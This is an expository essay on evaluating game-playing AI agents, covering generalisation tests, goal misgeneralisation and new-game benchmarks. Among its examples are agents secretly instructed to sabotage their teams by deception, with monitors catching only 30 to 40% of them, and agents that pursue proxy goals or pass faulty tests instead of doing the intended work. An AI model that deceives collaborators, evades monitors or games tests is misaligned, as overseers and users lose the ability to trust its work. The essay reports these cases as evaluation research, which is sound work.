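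Anyone relying on an agent's score should check the logs as well as the rules. If the logs show that the agent never placed an order on the market, its high score is not evidence of how well it trades, even though trading was available the whole time.

### Trading in the game and running a shop

Suppose an agent did learn to trade well in Neural MMO, and someone proposed putting it in charge of a small shop. Both jobs involve buying, selling and setting prices, so some of the skill might carry over. For example, the agent may have learned to buy goods when they are plentiful and hold them until they are scarce, which shopkeepers also need to know how to do.

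| | Trader in Neural MMO | Keeper of a small shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 16 item types in 10 quality levels | Anything a supplier will deliver |
| Customers | Other agents with the same set of actions | People who ask questions, haggle, complain and sometimes lie |
| Goal | A formula based on the game's variables | An owner's wishes, which may be vague or change |
| Worst result of a mistake | Death in the game and a lower score | Debt, a lawsuit or an injured customer |
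| After a bad week | A new round on a new map | The same debts and the same annoyed customers |

The trader in the game can stock at most sixteen types of item. It cannot give credit, offer a refund, hire an assistant, advertise or ask a customer what she would like to see on the shelves. It therefore cannot make the mistakes that come with running a real shop, such as misreading an email, promising goods it doesn't have, charging the wrong person, forgetting to pay tax or selling food that has gone off. A perfect record in the game would include none of these errors because the game makes them impossible.

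The same mistake may have different causes in a game and outside it. A trader in Neural MMO can sell at a loss because it has misjudged a price, but nobody can talk it into doing so. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded the AI that ran an office shop into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Suárez and colleagues write that combat and commerce in Neural MMO do not represent the real ones, and that they are confident the game would not be a useful platform for training systems to fight or trade in the real world. Their purpose was to study how agents learn. It would be a mistake to see "market" in a list of the game's features and take a good score as evidence of commercial ability.

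### How a change of score changed the play

Two tests with the same world and actions can measure different abilities because they score different things. *RuneBench* tests AI coding agents by having them play RuneScape, an online fantasy game in which characters earn experience points (XP) by practising skills such as woodcutting or fishing.

At first, an agent's task was to earn as much XP as possible in one skill within a fixed time. The winning agents mostly found a simple activity and repeated it with as few pauses as they could, which players call grinding. Exploring was a poor choice because it took time away from earning XP. The developer therefore changed the score to an agent's highest rate of XP gain in any 15-second window. After that, the winning runs used many places, methods and tricks.

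The effect can be large. In a hypothetical one-hour task, divided into 240 windows of 15 seconds, one agent chops the nearest tree throughout and earns 100 XP per window, for a total of 24,000. Another earns nothing for 55 minutes while it explores and gathers better equipment, then earns 400 XP in each of the last 20 windows, for a total of 8,000. The first agent's total XP is three times the second's, but its peak rate is only a quarter as high.

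The peak rate also has a weakness, since an agent that reaches a high rate for 15 seconds scores as well as one that sustains that rate all day. Someone who needs an agent for steady, repetitive work might prefer the original score. But the developer wanted to reward strategy and exploration, and the change seems right for that purpose.

How these agents act also affects what their scores mean. Each agent plays by writing short TypeScript programs, not by looking at the screen and pressing keys. The programs use a library of commands that read the state of the game and carry out actions on an emulated server. The agent also has a folder of files from the game's wiki, with skill guides, item statistics, character locations and quest walkthroughs. The library and the files are part of the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it observations, passes on its actions and manages its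 memory.

The developer built the library by running batches of agents, sorting their failures and missing features into categories, and improving the harness to fix them. This is a sensible way to stop clumsy controls from hiding an agent's ability to plan, but it also tailors the set of actions to the agents that the benchmark tests. An agent deployed at a company will probably have to use software that nobody has adapted to it, and documentation with more gaps than a popular game's wiki.

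The time limit favours some agents over others. Models tend to spend many minutes reading the files before they act, and some produce text slowly, so shorter tasks penalised them for reasons that had little to do with strategy, but longer tasks made the benchmark slow to run. The developer warns that the small number of runs and the game's complexity probably added a lot of noise to the results, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

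### The case for richer worlds

The gaps in Neural MMO could be a reason to use larger games rather than abandon games, because an agent can fail in a game safely and at little expense. Suárez and colleagues found that Neural MMO can simulate about 250 million agent steps a day on a single processor core, using agents that acted at random and could not die. Each step represents 0.6 seconds of play, so one core produces nearly five years of one agent's experience every day, more practice than any real shop could offer.

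Some jobs are done inside the game itself. Moufarek and Bolton suggest that a general game-playing agent could test new versions of a game during development, or serve as a companion to human players. The two lists may then be almost identical, and a good score in the game is direct evidence that the agent can do the job.

They also credit DeepMind's work on games with laying the foundations for AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. DeepMind's researchers carried over their methods and experience, but they trained AlphaFold on protein data instead of using AlphaGo for the task. This is a good argument for doing research with games, though it does not show that a trained agent can move from one world to another.

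DeepMind's most ambitious project of this kind involves EVE Online, a space game that has run since 2003. Thousands of players share a single universe, where they form alliances, fight wars and trade across thousands of star systems. Supply and demand come from the players themselves. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*, DeepMind acquired a minority stake in the game's developer, which was called CCP Games and is now Fenris Creations. Moufarek and Bolton list four abilities that they want to study there:

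- continual learning, which means gaining new skills without losing old ones while the world keeps changing;
- memory that lasts far longer than the stretch of text a present-day model can take in at once;
- planning over weeks, months or even years;
- dealing with many other players through cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade.

DeepMind chose the game partly because it expects current systems to struggle with it. Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* reports that Bolton named long-term planning and continual learning as skills AI has not fully mastered.

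In the inventory, EVE Online looks very different from CoinRun or Neural MMO. Losses persist, players choose their own goals, and the other parties include thousands of people with their own plans and grudges. However, the research begins in an offline copy, which the developer, quoted by 9to5Google, says is "not connected to Tranquility", the server on which people play. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which programmable structures allow the rules to change, and where DeepMind wants to study how people and agents can share a world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once their abilities are mature.

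This order protects the players, but the first stage lacks much of what makes EVE Online unusual. An offline copy can still have the ships, goods and star systems, and researchers can run it for months to test memory and planning. But the alliances and betrayals came from people, and an offline copy will have only the scripted or artificial players that researchers add. Results from this stage should count as evidence about an agent's long-term planning in a complicated world, and as much weaker evidence about how it deals with people.

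Brief news searches have found no results from the partnership since Moufarek and Bolton described it in August 2026. Other large games have produced results, including one from the same company. In October, Hawking's *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (2026) reported that four agents running on DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model had completed Minecraft, a building and survival game, by defeating its final opponent. They took just over a day and used about $520 of computing. Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* adds that the four were general-purpose coding agents that started in a randomly generated world without ready-made scripts, and that people intervened only to monitor safety.

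To finish Minecraft, a player has to gather materials, make equipment, visit other dimensions and find a hidden fortress, and a player who dies can lose everything they are carrying. Finishing the game is good evidence that agents can follow a long plan and recover from failures. However, the goal never changed, and the agents faced no human opponents.

The agents wrote 2,783 programs to play the game. This complicates the first question in the inventory, because an agent that can write code can combine the commands its designers provided into new actions. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the commands and what the agent could build from them.

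### Anthropic's agents in EVE

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run its own experiments with the EVE games. The Chinese news account 互联网的那点事 (2026) covered them on 8 November 2026 in *Anthropic让4个AI组队太空网游藏1个内鬼队友几乎没发现*. The Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys describes them more fully in *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*.

In one experiment, Claude models traded on a simulated version of EVE Online's market. Each began with 3 billion ISK, the game's currency, and tried to make as much profit as possible. Over nine simulated two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 averaged a return of 43%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 4%. The models did best with a simple strategy of buying cheaply and reselling at a small margin. They were much worse at predicting which goods would rise in price, and even the best model made a profit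 that way in only about half of the tests.

The simulator replayed buy and sell orders that players had placed in the past. This gave the models realistic prices and kept them away from the live economy, but replayed orders don't change in response to a new competitor. In the live game, rival traders might notice an agent's margins and undercut it, which would easily hurt a strategy that depends on small margins. The 43% return is impressive evidence that the model can find opportunities in a complicated market, but it is unknown how much of that return would remain once other traders responded.

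In the second experiment, four Claude agents worked as a team in EVE Frontier, each with its own character and ship. They had to gather resources, build a base, defeat enemies and finally produce a large warship. They divided most of the work themselves. Fights required faster decisions than a language model can make, so the agents wrote software that responded to attacks automatically. One team finished the first major tasks within twelve hours without losing a ship. No team completed the warship, and the best got about halfway.

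The researchers then secretly instructed one of the four agents to make its team fail, and warned the others that there might be a saboteur. The saboteurs mostly pretended to help while withholding information and giving bad advice, rather than attacking openly. Their teammates almost never identified them, and sometimes suspected an innocent member instead. Separate models that monitored the team's messages did somewhat better, but they caught only 30 to 40% of saboteurs when the researchers kept false accusations rare.

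The saboteurs were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that Claude would sabotage its colleagues unprompted. It does show a weakness in the other three agents, which tended to judge a proposal by how reasonable it sounded and gave too little thought to who might be making it. If every other party had been honest, that habit would have done them no harm and would not have shown up in their scores.

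## Testing on unseen levels and with familiar cues moved

An evaluator has to change something about the test to expose a hidden habit, such as the Claude agents' readiness to trust a saboteur. The mildest change is to use a new level from the same generator, which tests whether the agent's skill extends beyond the levels it practised. A more searching test separates cues that always occurred together in training, to find out which of them the agent was following.

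### The generalisation curve

A single generalisation gap describes one agent trained on one number of levels. To see how the gap changes as variety grows, researchers draw a generalisation curve:

1. Set aside some levels for testing and never train on them.
2. Build training sets of increasing size from the other levels, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000.
3. Train a new agent on each set, using the same algorithm and the same total amount of practice.
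4. Test each agent on its own training levels and on the held-out ones, without letting it learn any more.
5. Plot both scores against the number of training levels.

The amount of practice has to stay the same because an agent with more levels might otherwise do better just from having played longer.

Cobbe and colleagues drew this curve for CoinRun in 2018. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth got a fresh level in every episode and met about two million in all. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. They also compared two neural networks, a small one with three layers for processing images and a deeper one. Some of their results, as percentages of levels solved, were:

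| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every course they had practised but only two-thirds of the new ones. Among the small-network agents, the one trained on 100 levels has the best training score and the worst score on unseen levels, so training scores are misleading for choosing between them.

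The number of training levels needed to close the gap depends on both the agent and the game. At 4,000 levels, the deeper network had nearly closed its gap, while the small one still had a 12-point gap. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents in random mazes, where an agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it and has to remember the rest. After training on 8,000 mazes, agents solved 98.5% of those mazes and 83.3% of new ones. The gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes.

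*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 levels. But in many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers think the easier levels in a large set act as an unplanned curriculum, where agents learn skills that help on other levels.

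In another experiment, they trained agents in a way closer to how agents had usually trained on Atari games. The agent always began on the same first level, moved on to the same second level if it succeeded, and started again if it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in a random order, scores fell sharply because the agents had learned almost nothing about the game beyond the original sequence.

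Testing agents across many training-set sizes takes a lot of compute, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend a standard test with 500 training levels per game. They chose 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to generalise. A Procgen result under this protocol therefore covers only one training-set size, and an algorithm that does poorly might still do well with 50,000 levels.

All these figures are now dated. They describe fairly small networks that began with random behaviour and learned from pixels alone. An agent built on a large language model starts with a great deal of knowledge. It may need far fewer levels to learn a new game, or the game may already appear in its training text. The procedure still applies to such an agent, but its designer has to measure a new curve instead of relying on Procgen's figure of 10,000 levels.

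### When the other players change too

An agent trained alongside others can overfit to them as well as to the map. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) plotted generalisation curves for four multiplayer games. In one, players harvest apples that regrow only if some remain nearby. In the others, they cross a crowded grid without colliding, cook soup together or try to capture the other team's flag. The training sets had 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, and the test set had 100. In all four games, the gap between training and test performance was close to zero by about 1,000 training levels.

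In some games, wider training made agents worse on familiar levels. For Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess. On unseen levels, the rating rose with every increase in variety, from 258 for agents trained on one level to 1,369 for those trained on 10,000. On a level that all the agents had practised, those trained on 100 levels had the highest rating, 1,245, while those trained on 10,000 were rated 1,124. On the usual Elo scale, that 121-point lead means the 100-level agents would win about two matches in three against the 10,000-level agents. On unseen levels, the 10,000-level agents led by the same margin. A buyer whose agent will work in only one building might reasonably prefer the narrower training.

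In the apple game, an agent's score can depend heavily on the other players. The highest rewards went to agents trained on a single level and placed among five trained on many. The lowest went to agents trained on many levels and placed among five trained on only one. A likely explanation is that the widely trained agents had learned to leave some apples to regrow, and the narrowly trained ones ate them. Testing agents on new levels with their usual co-players would not reveal this effect.

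McKee and colleagues also varied the number of different agents that trained together on a single level. Agents trained in larger groups played better in the soup and flag games, but about the same in the other two. So an evaluator who wants to know how an agent copes with unfamiliar players has to keep some players, as well as some levels, out of training.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that passes all 100 levels in a held-out test might still fail on some levels that weren't in the test. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

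Let p be the share of all possible levels on which the agent fails. If the evaluator draws n levels independently, the probability that the agent passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

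If an agent completes 100 unseen levels without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 levels without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure in 100 levels raises the bound to about 4.7%.

The n in this formula counts levels, not episodes. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes without a failure, but on only 20 different levels, with 50 attempts at each. Using 1,000 for n gives a bound of 0.3%, but the correct n is 20, for which the exact bound is 13.9%. If one level in ten contains a jump that the agent can't make, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 levels contains it, in which case repeating those levels will never reveal the problem.

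One attempt at each of 1,000 levels gives a much better estimate of performance on new levels than 50 attempts at each of 20. The repeated attempts help measure how reliable the agent is on those 20 levels, which matters if luck strongly affects each attempt.

Levels can also be less independent than they seem. A hundred office tasks written by filling in ten templates may be closer to ten levels than to a hundred. And if the developers tried several versions of an agent on the held-out levels and kept the best one, those levels are no longer a fair test of it, because they were used to choose it. Testing the chosen agent on a new set of levels solves that problem.

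The bound, like the generalisation gap, applies only to levels drawn from the same source. Three thousand runs without a failure on CoinRun courses with the coin at the far right give no bound for courses where the coin is somewhere else.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

When an agent fails on a new Procgen level, the layout, the background and the enemies may all have changed at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the failure. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of the image at a time and kept the rest of the game the same.

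Their game is a simple platformer in which a character has to travel right, over obstacles, before time runs out. They made 34 pairs of settings. In each pair, agents trained with one appearance and took the test with another that differed in a single respect. The rules, rewards and available actions stayed the same. For each pair they trained ten agents for 25 million steps each, using a standard algorithm and an ordinary image-processing network. Averaged over each group of pairs, the results were:

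| What changed | Success before the change | Success after it | Fall in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| The character's own appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |

The design makes it easy to attribute these failures. The agents in this benchmark respond only to the current image. If O(o | s) is the probability of seeing image o when the game is in state s, the agent's behaviour in that state is

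π′(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O(o | s)

Changing the appearance changes O, and therefore π′, but nothing else. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the agent's expected return under the new appearance equals the expected return of π′ in the unchanged game. So when success falls from 83% to 11%, the agent must be choosing different actions in the same situations because they look different.

The last column shows why the choice of score matters. When the layout changed from cyan to red, agents travelled almost as far as before, but far fewer finished the course. A score that gave credit for distance would have made this look like a minor problem.

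Success rates can also be misleading. A policy that held down "right" and "jump" on every step, without looking at the picture, finished 59% of the time, about as often as agents whose character had changed appearance (60%). But the blind policy's return was about −5,000, compared with about −400 for the agents, because the game deducts points for jumping and for wasted time. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend reading success rate and return together.

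Agents coped better with new backgrounds when they had trained on varied ones. A purple background cut the success rate of agents trained on plain black by 92%, while three new colours cut the success rate of agents trained on red, green and blue by only 19%. Agents trained with three different background pictures succeeded just as often with a fourth. Domain randomisation applies the same idea by deliberately varying a simulator's details during training.

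After a pilot study, Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs to include both severe and mild cases, so the averages do not estimate how often a change of appearance makes agents fail in general. They also recorded the best value each agent reached on each measure during training. This fairly tests whether a gap could close at all, and it makes the collapses more convincing. But a developer can't use data from a future deployment to decide when to stop training, so scores in practice would probably be lower.

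The same method works for features other than appearance. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-dimensional survival game whose world generator can adjust single features, such as the number of predators or the width of a gap the agent has to jump. An evaluator could widen the gap step by step and record the width at which the agent starts to fall in, which is more useful than its average performance over whatever gaps the generator produces.

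### Moving the coin

KAGE-Bench agents fail by not finishing the course. An agent can also finish the course and still fail because finishing was not the goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Detecting this requires a different kind of test, in which the evaluator lists the cues that always accompanied reward in training, builds levels where those cues point to different actions, and watches which cue the agent follows.

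Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin in the game CoinRun. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When they tested the agents with the coin somewhere else within reach, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end, because they had learned to go right.

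The result needs a baseline, since an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would do so. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, shows why this is necessary. An agent trained on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the end, got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the small difference could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Although 100,000 levels is ample variety by the standards of the generalisation curve, the coin's position never varied during training.

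Either "go right" or "go to the wall" could explain the agents' behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test which the agents had learned. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. Their training algorithm also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and an evaluator who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

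Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also found that more varied training in CoinRun prevented the problem.

The 2% figure may not apply to other games, however. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was placed at random within a region near the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. The games differ, so the comparison is loose, but a few training examples with the goal far from its usual place may help more than many with the goal close to it.

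Tests can also separate cues other than position, such as colour and shape. In another maze, the reward in training was always a yellow line. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training gave no reason to prefer shape over colour, so it's hard to say that the agents got it wrong. The network's own tendencies determined which cue they followed. A developer who wanted the agents to seek lines would have had to include lines of other colours in training.

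In a third game, the agents collected keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest opened. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In tests where keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The substitute goal, collecting keys, was a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. An agent that gathers money, files or permissions because they were always useful in training would be making the same mistake.

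An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when only the length of the episode changes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact but earned no reward themselves. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this, because their training had included time without monsters. Anyone who tests an agent on one-hour tasks and then runs it for a week should expect some failures of this kind.

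### Why competence can make the failure worse

Another example from Shah and colleagues distinguishes a failure of ability from a failure of goal. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order.

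The agent followed the new partner too and kept losing points, although it could see its past rewards and so had evidence throughout that something was wrong. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually score 0 or 1. Following the bad partner led to a large negative score because the agent was still very good at moving around obstacles and reaching spheres.

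Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent has the abilities that the intended goal requires. They treat an agent as capable of a task if a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. They admit that this test is provisional, but it helps an evaluator decide what to do next. More practice may be enough for an agent that lacks an ability, while one that has the ability but uses it for something else may need new kinds of training levels.

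Langosco and colleagues offer a different definition, based on whether the agent's path looks more like an attempt to reach *some* goal or a fixed routine. In a small grid world, this definition correctly distinguished an agent heading for the wrong square from one that was lost. But the calculation requires a list of all the goals the agent might have, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

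### Why a high score cannot reveal the wrong goal

If the coin is always at the end of the course, an agent that follows the rule "get the coin" can behave identically to one that follows the rule "go right". The two agents then get the same score on every training level and on every held-out level from the same generator. Testing on more levels from that generator gives a more precise estimate of the shared score, but does not show which rule the developer's agent follows.

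Separating the cues occasionally during training helps only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary reinforcement learning is susceptible to goal misgeneralisation when training situations that separate the cues are rare enough, because an agent with the wrong goal then earns nearly the best possible average reward.

The numbers from CoinRun show how small the difference can be. Suppose 2% of levels have a moved coin, and an agent that goes right picks it up by accident in 55.5% of those. If it never fails otherwise, it misses the coin in 2% × 44.5% of levels, or about 0.9%, so its overall score is 99.1%. An evaluator who drew 300 levels at random would expect about six moved coins and three failures. The failures would look like ordinary mistakes unless somebody watched where the character went. If the evaluator instead moved the coin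 in all 300 levels, the same agent would miss it about 133 times.

The random sample estimates how often the agent will fail if deployment resembles training, and the 3/n bound applies to it. The constructed levels show what the agent does when two cues conflict, but its failure rate on them doesn't predict its failure rate in use, which depends on how often such conflicts arise.

The second test covers only the cues that somebody thinks to move. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that schedules Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than arrange what she prefers. When the pandemic comes, it keeps booking tables and may even try to talk her out of a video call. A tester in 2018 could have varied the restaurants, friends and times of day without thinking to include a pandemic.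 Every training environment holds too many features constant for anyone to vary them all.

Broader searches may make testing less dependent on guesswork. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 environments that differ from training. It aims to predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new setting from how the agent was trained. If that became possible, evaluators could concentrate their tests on the cues that agents trained in a given way are most likely to confuse.

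### The same test for language-model agents

Language models can also learn the wrong rule from examples, even without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample conversations in which a computer works out a sum such as x + y − 3. Every sum had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for each one before answering. Gopher then handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question such as "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

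The samples fitted two rules equally well, "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering". Only a sum with nothing missing could show which one the model was following. The experiment shows that the problem is not limited to small networks in arcade games. However, it dates from 2022, and current models are far more capable, so it is not evidence that they would make this particular mistake.

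For agents that carry out long tasks, the worry is that they will confuse two cues, whether a job is right and whether it looks right to whoever gives the reward. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such systems fail, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that even a small difference in goal can affect many later actions before anyone notices. Checking each step of the agent's reasoning may help, but the review notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where each step is easy to check. That evidence does not show that such checks would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. These concerns are reasons to run the test, but they don't show how often current agents would fail it.

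*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the problem precise with an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. If the reward depends on an evaluator's verdict, the agent may learn to predict the verdict instead of the truth. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, because predicting either one would have earned the same reward.

An evaluator could adapt the moved-coin experiment to a coding agent by planting mistakes in the tests used to judge its work. Suppose that in training, programs that did what the customer asked always passed their tests. The evaluator writes a new task in which one test requires the wrong result, so a program can't both pass the tests and do what the customer asked. An agent that satisfies the faulty test without mentioning the conflict may be aiming to pass tests, or it may not have noticed the conflict.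 To find out which, the evaluator can show the same agent the request and the test on their own and ask whether they agree. If the agent easily finds the mistake when asked, lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it didn't mention the conflict during the task.

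## Testing on games the agent has never seen

An evaluator who moves a coin or plants a faulty test learns how an agent handles that particular change. Some researchers want evidence about unfamiliar situations in general, so they test the agent on many games that are new to it. They compare how well it plays with how well people play when the games are also new to them and they have the same amount of time, or they compare how many moves each needs. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether 400 points after two minutes of an unknown game is good or bad.

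### The games people invent

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, propose drawing the test games from what they call the Multiverse of Human Games. This contains every game that people could design for other people to play and enjoy, weighted towards the games people are more likely to create and pass on. In their view, an agent that could learn a representative sample of these games as well as a typical person, given the same practice time, would have something close to human general ability.

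The argument for testing agents on unfamiliar games starts with the observation that children and many animals play, apparently to practise for problems they will meet later. Games are condensed versions of real activities that are safe to practise. For example, strategy games involve managing resources, and social deduction games involve lying and catching liars. Designers have made games out of nearly every human skill, so an agent that can learn any of them must have most of the abilities people need in life. People also lose interest in games that are trivial or impossible, which keeps the difficulty in a useful range.

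However, people tend to choose games they enjoy, so games leave out much ordinary work, such as waiting three weeks and then dealing with a supplier who disputes an invoice. The case for using games as a proxy is also weaker for machines than for people, because a game that exercises an ability in people may not exercise it in a machine. Ying and colleagues found that models beat the median person on a handful of easy, casual games, where a player can score highly by carrying out a simple strategy very quickly.

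### Rebuilding popular games

Using the original games would be difficult. Most are under copyright, they run on incompatible software, and many move too fast for a language model. Developers may also have trained their models on the popular ones. The AI GameStore therefore produces simplified copies, in four stages:

1. **Sourcing.** The researchers took 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from Steam, a shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which ones a person could play within minutes, without specialist knowledge and for a numerical score. They kept 100.
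2. **Generation.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version from each game's description, and automated tests looked for bugs. A person then played it and asked for changes until it was fun, which took 4.7 rounds on average.
3. **Annotation.** Three of the researchers rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game demands of seven abilities: visual processing, timing, memory, planning, working out hidden mechanics, physical reasoning and social reasoning.
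4. **Evaluation.** People and models played the same versions.

A new game takes about half an hour to make, so the researchers can replace games that developers have started to train on. They published 10 of the first 100 and kept the rest private. But the filters also affect which games are in the sample, because the first stage rejects a game that takes forty hours to learn even though it belongs in the Multiverse.

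### Seven models against 106 people

The researchers recruited 106 people online and gave each of them ten games, with two minutes per game, so each game had ten or eleven players. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The harness paused the game after each second of play, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for the next second's key presses.

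The researchers write in their summary that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games, but their detailed results are more uneven. The models mostly reached 10 to 30% of the median person's score on roughly two-thirds of the games and less than 1% on the rest.

GPT-5.2 scores 8.5 overall, on a scale where the median person scores 100. The overall score is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the scores from all hundred games together and taking the hundredth root. Suppose a model scores 25 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35. Its ordinary average is about 17, but its geometric mean is about 8, because very low scores pull a geometric mean down more. You therefore can't tell from the overall score whether an agent is fairly weak at every game or copes with most and is helpless in the rest, and the second kind of agent is much harder to use safely.

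Models did worst on games annotated as demanding memory, planning or working out hidden mechanics, and their scores fell further as games demanded more abilities at once. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as the human players, but slow reactions do not seem to explain their low scores, since they did about as badly on games that need no quick timing.

All seven models date from 2025, and scores on a different set of unfamiliar games have since risen greatly, so 8.5 is a poor guide to what current models would score. The suite's makers also describe it as easy, and its computer-controlled characters are too simple to test much social reasoning.

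### Whole commercial games

Julian Togelius and colleagues (2026) propose a much harder test, using the top 100 commercial games. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of their paper, a truly general player would learn a new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to the game or millions of simulated attempts.

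They think every existing method falls short. Reinforcement learning produces agents that are expert only in the exact scenarios they practised. Planning programs such as those for chess need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models have learned mainly from text and have little experience of acting. When they do well at a famous game, they often have help from software written for that game.

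Tens of hours of play would test things that two minutes cannot, such as whether an agent still uses what it learned days earlier. But the top 100 games also have the most guides and videos, so it would be hard to show that a model had no prior knowledge of them. Ying and colleagues rebuild their games partly to avoid this problem.

NYU adds that an AI unable to handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. But in their paper, Togelius and colleagues treat coding as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that models have mastered through heavy training. An agent can therefore be very good at one kind of work and still fail at every new game it meets, so those failures are a reason to distrust it with unfamiliar work but not with work it has practised.

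SIMA 2, the successor to DeepMind's SIMA, can carry its skill between commercial games. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, class it among agents that keep the same trained network from game to game, which AlphaZero could not do. When DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in late 2025, it reported that the agent could follow instructions in two games it had not trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft.

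This is real transfer, though to a fairly similar game. ASKA has a lot in common with Valheim, another Viking survival game that SIMA plays, and the agent uses a keyboard and mouse in both. The user also tells SIMA 2 what to do, so its success in a new world is little evidence of whether an agent could work out for itself what that world requires.

### Hidden rules and hidden goals

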